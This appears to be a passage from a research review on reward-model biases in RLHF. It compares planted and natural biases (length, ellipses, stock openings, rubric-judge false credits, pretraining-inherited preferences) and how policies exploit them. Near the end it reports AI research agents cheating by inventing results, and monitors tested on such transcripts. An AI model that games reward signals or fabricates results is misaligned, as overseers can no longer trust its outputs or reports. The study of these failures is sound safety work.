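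For other features, the training labels are a poor guide to what people like. Annotators had chosen the response with more jargon slightly more often than not, but on the controlled pairs people favored jargon much less than the reward models did. The annotators had probably chosen those responses for something that came with the jargon, such as expertise. Across all five features in the study, the amount of a feature in a response correlated positively with reward models choosing that response (+0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with people choosing it (−0.12).

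Accidental patterns like this can be strong. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that separate chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench 2. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the chosen response, with an odds ratio of 161. Headings helped to predict the chosen answer to factual questions, and a teacherly opening helped to predict it in maths. The safety labels aren't mistaken, since refusing a dangerous request is usually right, but a reward model trained on similar data could learn to reward an apology regardless of whether the request is dangerous. The search examined only the data, so it doesn't show that any reward model has learned this.

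### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A reward model starts as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, and it may keep some of the biases it acquired from that text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

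Psychologists have compiled lists of "agency" words, which concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words, which concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". As answers to positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring answers to the positive questions, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

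The same split appears before any preference training. For two language models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second:

implied reward for a word ∝ log (probability under Llama / probability under Gemma)

This is the drift-penalty formula for the best policy, solved for the score. Christian and colleagues weighted it by the word's probability to keep words that neither model would produce from dominating. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "Love".

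Differences between developers' training data could have explained the results for the ten published reward models, so the team also trained its own. They gave a Llama and a Gemma model the same 77,000 preference pairs and the same settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and closing most of it seemed to require about 100,000 pairs.

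Even that may not be enough for other models or methods. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

Such biases may survive from pretraining largely unchanged because few preference pairs can alter them. A pair can change the bonus for a feature only if its two responses differ in that feature, and responses about programming or recipes rarely differ in whether they value freedom over love. However, the experiments mostly used one-word answers, so they don't show how much these preferences affect the score of a whole essay.

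### A retrained reward model and its next set of exploits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes experiments that give some idea of the natural biases a reward model can have. In one, a 35-billion-parameter policy learned to write a counsellor's replies using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In a similar experiment with short stories, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

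In another run, a language model read 32 replies every five steps and described any bad habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. It listed 20 habits, such as asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words at length and offering a menu of options. More than 90% of the first policy's replies had at least one of these habits, and the average reply had more than four.

To repair the reward model, the team added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, a reply with none of the 20 habits beat a reply with at least one. A policy exploited the retrained model too, and the search then produced a list of 15 habits.

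At least six of these 15 habits closely match habits on the original list of 20, and "Stacked multi-part questions" has the same title on both lists, though the paper describes the 15 as mostly different. Some are clearly different, such as curt sign-offs like "Night." and praise for the patient's remarks as "really useful". Retraining therefore left some of the known exploits in place and did not prevent new ones.

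The lists allow a very rough estimate of the total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The original reward model has two such samples, because the team also ran the search while training on longer conversations and found 13 habits. By a loose comparison of the descriptions, about six of those match the first list. If the two searches were independent and every habit were equally easy to find, the total would be about

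20 × 13 / 6 ≈ 43

The estimate would be 65 with four matches and about 33 with eight. The true number could be higher, because both searches are likely to find the most noticeable habits, which lowers the estimate. It could also be lower, because several of the habits may come from one underlying preference for elaborate replies.

The count also depends on how finely researchers divide the biases. One benchmark used in *BiasReducer* (2026) distinguishes seven superficial qualities, including an air of authority and emotional tone. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six suspected preferences in one reward model from just 50 pairs of responses, including preferences for prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. No published list includes evidence that it is complete.

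The second round of exploitation also has an explanation that doesn't require a huge supply of biases. For each new pair, the team chose a preferred reply that the original reward model scored in the top quarter. If that model overrated a habit that the search had missed, the habit would tend to appear in the preferred replies, and training on the new pairs would teach the same bias again. Having an independent judge choose the preferred replies would show how much of the second list came from this selection method.

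### Natural exploitation of a rubric

Exploitation is harder to notice when an AI judge grades responses against a rubric, because the judge can be wrong about each criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met.

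With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the policy's new credits were false. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. These figures are conservative because a credit counted as false only if all three models rejected it.

The false credits were of three main types, each responsible for roughly a third of the cases. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and see a doctor within a day. The judge might give credit for:

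- half of the requirement, such as stopping the ibuprofen
- something it inferred, such as a doctor's visit that the answer only hints at
- something related but less specific, such as general advice to be careful with painkillers

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The policy earned more and more credit for answers that nearly met the criteria. No single feature took over in these results the way the word "galactic" took over every story.

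On HealthBench, which the policies hadn't trained on, the medical policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, though the weak judge was still giving it high scores. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a better judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria, the difference between the two probabilities should shrink. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the frontier models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. It can show when a policy has stopped improving by the rubric's standards, but not whether those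 standards are the right ones.

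## How well do planted biases stand in for natural ones?

Policies exploit a reward model's preference for a feature in much the same way whether that preference is planted or natural. Planted biases are less useful for judging how hard natural ones are to find and remove, mainly because experimenters tend to choose features that are simple, known in advance and unrelated to quality.

### Length as the whole reward

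An experiment from 2023 shows how closely an artificial reward can reproduce the effects of a learned one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has questions with human preferences between long answers, Stack has technical questions whose answers readers had upvoted, and RLCD has conversations with synthetic preferences. For each dataset, the team trained one policy against an ordinary learned reward model and another against a formula that depended only on length:

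reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

On WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens. Regardless of content, an answer of exactly that length scored 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5.

The table shows the average length of each policy's answers and how often they beat the starting policy's answers. The last row shows the results of picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, without any training.

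| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Longest of eight | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

With 500 test prompts per dataset, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test showed no real difference between the two rewards. Length also explains much of the gain in the learned models' reward during ordinary training. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after that training, the remaining gain was only 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

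The win rates come from language models that stand in for human annotators and may themselves favour long answers. But length alone did not determine which answers won. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers were longer than the length-only policy's answers but won only slightly more than half of their comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty led the policy to lengthen its answers with description instead of repetition. Without that penalty, the length-only policy's answers on RLCD averaged 163 tokens, and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

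Policies with similar win rates can also behave differently. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the learned reward wrote answers nearly twice as long as the length-only policy's, and its win rate was 2 points higher. The length-only reward falls once an answer passes a target length, while a learned preference for length may have no such limit. The result may also not hold for newer reward models, several of which penalise padding.

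### Translation errors that nobody planted

Pang and colleagues found that a planted bias and a natural one had similar effects on the models they trained. When they planted a preference for Sudoku grids ending in 7, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. In the natural case, the experts who annotated translations for their Chinese-to-English scorer had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors. When a translation model trained against this scorer, the share of its sampled translations containing an ellipsis rose to over three quarters.

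In both cases the reward rose while the outputs got no better or got worse. The translation model had scored 23.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, when trained only to imitate examples. After reinforcement learning it never scored above 21.0.

However, the Sudoku labels were false, while the ellipsis labels may well have been right, because some sentences call for an ellipsis. Accurate labels can therefore create an exploitable bias, but this is hard to see in experiments that plant a bias by mislabelling. The natural bias was also less predictable, since in other runs the translation model overused "conduct" or "in accordance with" instead of ellipses.

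Pang and colleagues found a similar match for errors from gaps in the data. They trained another Sudoku scorer only on grids ending in 1. It accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. The policy's reward then rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

In the natural version, a scorer rated whether a summary was faithful to a set of news articles. Its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens, but more than 90% of the summaries from the policy trained against it were at most two tokens long. A nearly empty summary contradicts nothing in the articles, so a check for faithfulness would not rule it out.

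These comparisons suggest that planted biases resemble natural ones in kind. They can't show whether the two spread equally fast or do equal harm, because the tasks, models and scorers all differed.

### When length is informative

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and label every pair correctly. The longer answer is better in 70 of them, perhaps because it covers more. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches 70 of the labels, even though no annotator cared about length.

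Now suppose a reward model can identify the better answer from the content in 60 of the pairs but not in the other 40. If length is as informative in those 40 as it is overall, using it there gives 28 correct judgements, for a total of 88. A reward model that ignores length does no better than chance on those 40, getting about 20 right for a total of about 80, so removing the preference for length loses about eight correct judgements.

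If experimenters instead add a prefix to one answer in each pair at random, the better answer gets the prefix about half the time. In the 40 uncertain pairs, a reward model that prefers the prefixed answer gets about 20 right, and so does one that ignores the prefix, so removing the preference does not lower accuracy.

How well length predicts quality also depends on the policy. The figure of 70 describes answers written before anyone rewarded length. Once a policy learns to pad its answers, longer ones may no longer be better, and a preference for length that used to make the reward model more accurate can make it less accurate. In contrast, the correct bonus for a meaningless prefix is zero both before and after training.

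Singhal and colleagues saw this kind of drawback in real data. They discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference, then retrained the reward models. The table shows the correlations between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation before and after | Accuracy before and after |
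|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72, −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55, −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67, 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on every dataset. Some of the drop may come from having fewer training pairs, and some from losing a clue that still worked on the test data.

A less accurate reward model did not always produce a worse policy. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer, compared with 257 for the policy trained with the ordinary one, and won 57% of comparisons between the two. Winning with shorter answers is a strong result if the simulated annotators favour length. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44%. Experimenters who remove a planted prefix don't have to work out whether doing so will make the policy better or worse.

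Most planted features are also less closely tied to quality than length is. In CHERRL, the odds ratios between the feature and success ranged from 0.53 to 1.09. For length, the shares in the table correspond to odds ratios of 1.6, 2.2 and 2.9, if the longer answer is treated as having the feature and the preferred answer as the success. The comparison is rough because some of those preferences may reflect a taste for length rather than better answers.

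### When no data can separate the two

The hardest case is a feature that rises and falls exactly with quality. Liu and colleagues prove that preference data then can't show whether annotators responded to the feature or only to quality. Their proof starts from a Bradley-Terry-style formula in which both can affect the score difference between two responses:

score difference = a × quality difference + b × feature difference

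If the feature difference always equals k times the quality difference, this becomes

score difference = (a + b × k) × quality difference

The labels depend only on the sum a + b × k. A decrease in a can offset any increase in b, so a reward model that ignores the feature and one that rewards it can fit every label equally well. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them.

For example, suppose the better answer is exactly 100 words longer for each extra point of quality. The three reward models below then all give a score difference of 2 to any pair that differs by one point of quality. They disagree only when a policy breaks the pattern by adding 300 words of padding.

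| Points per unit of quality | Points per 100 words | Gain from 300 words of padding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 |

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated with quality, and length clearly isn't. But separating two features takes more data as their correlation grows. In ordinary regression, estimating each weight with the same precision takes about five times as many examples at a correlation of 0.9 as it does with uncorrelated features, and about 50 times as many at 0.99.

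An independently planted phrase avoids the problem. If experimenters attach it to the chosen response in 80% of pairs, regardless of how much better that response is, the phrase sometimes appears in a much better response, sometimes in a slightly better one, and sometimes in the worse one. The data can therefore separate the phrase's bonus of 1.39 from the weight on quality.

The data alone would still suggest that annotators liked the planted phrase. Experimenters know that it didn't affect the annotators' choices because they inserted it afterward. They also have the original responses without the phrase. Nobody has an equivalent version of WebGPT for length, because an answer can't keep its content and have no length.

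*Alignment Tampering* reports that training can amplify a bias that correlates with quality even if annotators don't favour the bias itself, but not when the correlation is negligible.

Experiments that plant phrases unrelated to quality make remedies look safer than they are, because such phrases carry no useful information for a remedy to destroy. They may also exaggerate the harm of exploiting a bias, because adding a stock phrase contributes nothing of value, whereas making a response longer can add useful detail, as the length-only policies perhaps did.

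### One bias or many

Wang and colleagues planted one bias per training run in CHERRL, although they note that the design could include several. Real reward models have many biases at once, and these are often correlated. Lamparth and colleagues, for instance, link length to sycophancy in language models' responses. Their length penalty left a policy less accurate and slightly more confident.

This may help explain the odd result on RLCD, where the correlation between length and reward hardly fell after balancing. If responses containing a stock phrase win as often as they lose, the best-fitting bonus for the phrase is zero. But length goes along with other features, such as detail, so a reward model that still overrates detail will tend to score longer answers higher even if it gives no bonus for length itself.

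Singhal and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their reward models were unsure about most training pairs, and the few confident predictions, including most of the confidently wrong ones, followed length. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have had disproportionate influence. Under either explanation, a method that should work exactly on a planted phrase left most of a natural bias in place.

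Correcting several biases together may work better than correcting fewer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that correcting five types of bias at once gave the best balance between two tests of the resulting policies, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, although it came first on only one of the three measures reported. A planted-bias experiment with one feature can't show this advantage, so it will tend to make remedies that deal with one bias at a time look better than they are.

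### Phrases and matters of degree

When a planted bias gives a fixed bonus for using a phrase, a policy that already uses the phrase has nothing more to gain from it. A 0.5-point bonus can offset a quality loss of at most 0.5 points. A preference for longer answers worth 0.1 points per 100 words can offset the same loss with 500 extra words, and twice that loss with 1,000. Experiments with such phrase bonuses can therefore understate how far a natural bias could pull a policy away from good answers.

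Planted biases may make exploitation look slower to start than it is with natural ones. A policy's samples differ in length from the first training step, so if a reward model has a natural bias towards length, reinforcement learning can favour longer answers immediately. A bonus for a planted phrase has no effect until the policy happens to produce that phrase.

The length-only reward shows that experimenters can plant a graded preference. A preference that appears only in some contexts is harder to imitate. Pang and colleagues describe a natural case in German-to-English translation, where they used BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, as the reward. Training raised the average BLEURT score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5. But on source texts longer than 180 tokens, the translations became more and more repetitive.

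The repetition barely affected BLEURT's scores. Among those long texts, translations in which more than 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats averaged 42.7, and those with less than 20% averaged 42.3. Only 0.01% of the translations in BLEURT's training data were that long, and only 0.02% were that repetitive. A stronger drift penalty did not eliminate the problem.

In CHERRL, by contrast, a flagged phrase earns the same bonus for every prompt. Researchers can spot its effect in almost any sample of responses, but could miss the repetition in a sample with few long texts. A detector that does well on a uniform bonus may do much worse on a bias that depends on context.

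### Common and rare features

Planted features can be more or less common than natural ones, so experiments can overstate or understate how readily a policy exploits a bias. Some experimenters first fine-tune a policy to use the feature. This makes exploitation more likely, but its speed is then a poor guide to how long a policy without this fine-tuning would take. Others choose a feature that the policy almost never produces, so a bias can look harmless only because the policy hasn't found it. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened in two of CHERRL's eight combinations of bias and dataset.

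The known natural biases are also a skewed sample. Researchers usually learn about a bias after a policy has started to exploit it, so their lists overrepresent features that policies readily produce. A reward model could have many other biases that no policy has yet exploited.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI agents that carry out machine-learning research. In early experiments, agents rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it, and when they did, they used only a few methods, such as inventing results. The team widened the range by inserting artificial cheating into honest transcripts, so a monitor's average score on the resulting collection depends partly on how often the team chose to insert each type.

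### Biases from labels and from pretraining

When experimenters plant a bias through preference pairs, those pairs are its main source, so deleting them or adding pairs that contradict them should remove most of it. This may not work for a preference that the reward model inherited from its starting model.

Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different preferences between words such as "freedom" and "love" even after identical preference training. In earlier work on ten leading reward models, the starting model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how differently they ranked words. The difference between the Llama and Gemma language models also tended to grow with model size, so it is unlikely to be limited to small models.

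*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examines how reward models' preferences change when prefixes are added. Before preference training, each starting model had its own recognisable pattern of preferences. After training, the reward models' patterns were similar, which suggests that most of this bias came from the preference data.

The two findings are compatible. Both teams saw training reduce the differences between starting models, but they measured different preferences. A dataset may contain plenty of evidence about one feature and almost none about another. Training would then replace the starting model's tendency on the first feature but not on the second.

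Planted label biases therefore make repairing the data look more effective than it is. A reward model trained on a perfectly cleaned dataset could still inherit a preference from its starting model. Planting a bias in the starting model before preference training would match such cases more closely, but the planting method itself can affect how visible the bias is, as Szablewski and colleagues found for habits planted in language models.

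### Biases that nobody has described

Experimenters know in advance to count a planted phrase, but someone had to notice the ellipsis before they could measure it the same way. Pang and colleagues expect that if developers suppress such tokens, a policy may find more obscure features that are harder to interpret.

Any comparison between planted and natural biases is limited because researchers can include only the natural ones they have found. *Aligning Autoresearch* used GPT-5.6 Sol to search transcripts for natural cheating, then had people check the candidates. Its collection therefore leaves out any cheating that the model missed.

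Suppose a first search finds 70% of natural cases, and a new detector finds 80% of those. If the detector misses everything the first search missed, it has found only 56% of all natural cases. The 80% figure is accurate for the collected cases but overstates how well the detector finds natural cases overall. Planted cases avoid this problem because experimenters know every bias they inserted. Results on planted cases can still be misleading, though, if experimenters choose to plant the same kinds of bias that are easy to notice.

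### Side-by-side evidence

Nobody seems to have tested the same remedy, detector or training method on both a planted bias and a natural one that match in feature, strength and frequency. Several studies come close on one of these points.

Liu and colleagues tested their remedy, which adds answers from other questions to the training data, on both natural length bias and a planted prefix. When the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of its choices fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770 with the remedy, and their length-corrected win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The model also chose responses with the planted prefix less often.

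The remedy therefore helped in both cases, but the results don't show whether it helped equally. The rate at which the team inserted the prefix gives the correct answer for that bias, but nobody knows whether 1,770 characters is the right length, too short or still too long.

Singhal and colleagues used a similar remedy on length in 2023. It lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, without reducing accuracy. At least on those older reward models, about half of the natural bias remained on WebGPT and about two-thirds on Stack and RLCD.

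Lyu and colleagues provide the closest comparison for the timing of exploitation. They planted a flaw in a maths judge, and it took about as many rewards to exploit as the natural flaws did. This is encouraging, but they did only one run with a planted flaw, and it involved a different feature.

Christian and colleagues planted a preference in a Gemma model by fine-tuning it to favour ten words connected with authority, then tested which of several formulas best recovered those words. They applied that formula to the natural difference between Gemma and Llama, where "Freedom" and "Love" came out near opposite ends of the ranking. The planted words showed that the formula could find a known shift, but there is no equivalent list for the natural difference, so the formula's success rate there is unknown.

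*Aligning Autoresearch* tests the same monitors on 41 transcripts with natural cheating and 128 with inserted cheating. The monitors had to identify the exact commands involved. The best one, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed commands and false alarms. That score averages over all 169 transcripts, so it doesn't show whether the monitor did better on natural or inserted cheating. Scores of about 50 on natural cases and 70 on inserted ones would give the same average, as would 80 on natural cases and 60 on inserted ones.

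Research on detecting language models' false statements gives some reason to expect planted biases to differ from natural ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of the benchmarks in that field, separates natural errors from synthetic ones that researchers wrote or generated on purpose. According to the paper, good performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones. It also describes an intermediate group, in which models make genuine errors under conditions that researchers designed to elicit them. The filtered reviews in *Beyond Reward Hacking* resemble this group, because the texts were real and only their selection was artificial.

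Zhang and colleagues studied the best-matched pair of biased reward models. One had a planted preference for bold text and the other a natural one, and the two preferences were almost equally strong in probe pairs. But the researchers' policy experiments left out the reward model with the natural preference, so they don't show whether a policy would have exploited that preference as much as the planted one.
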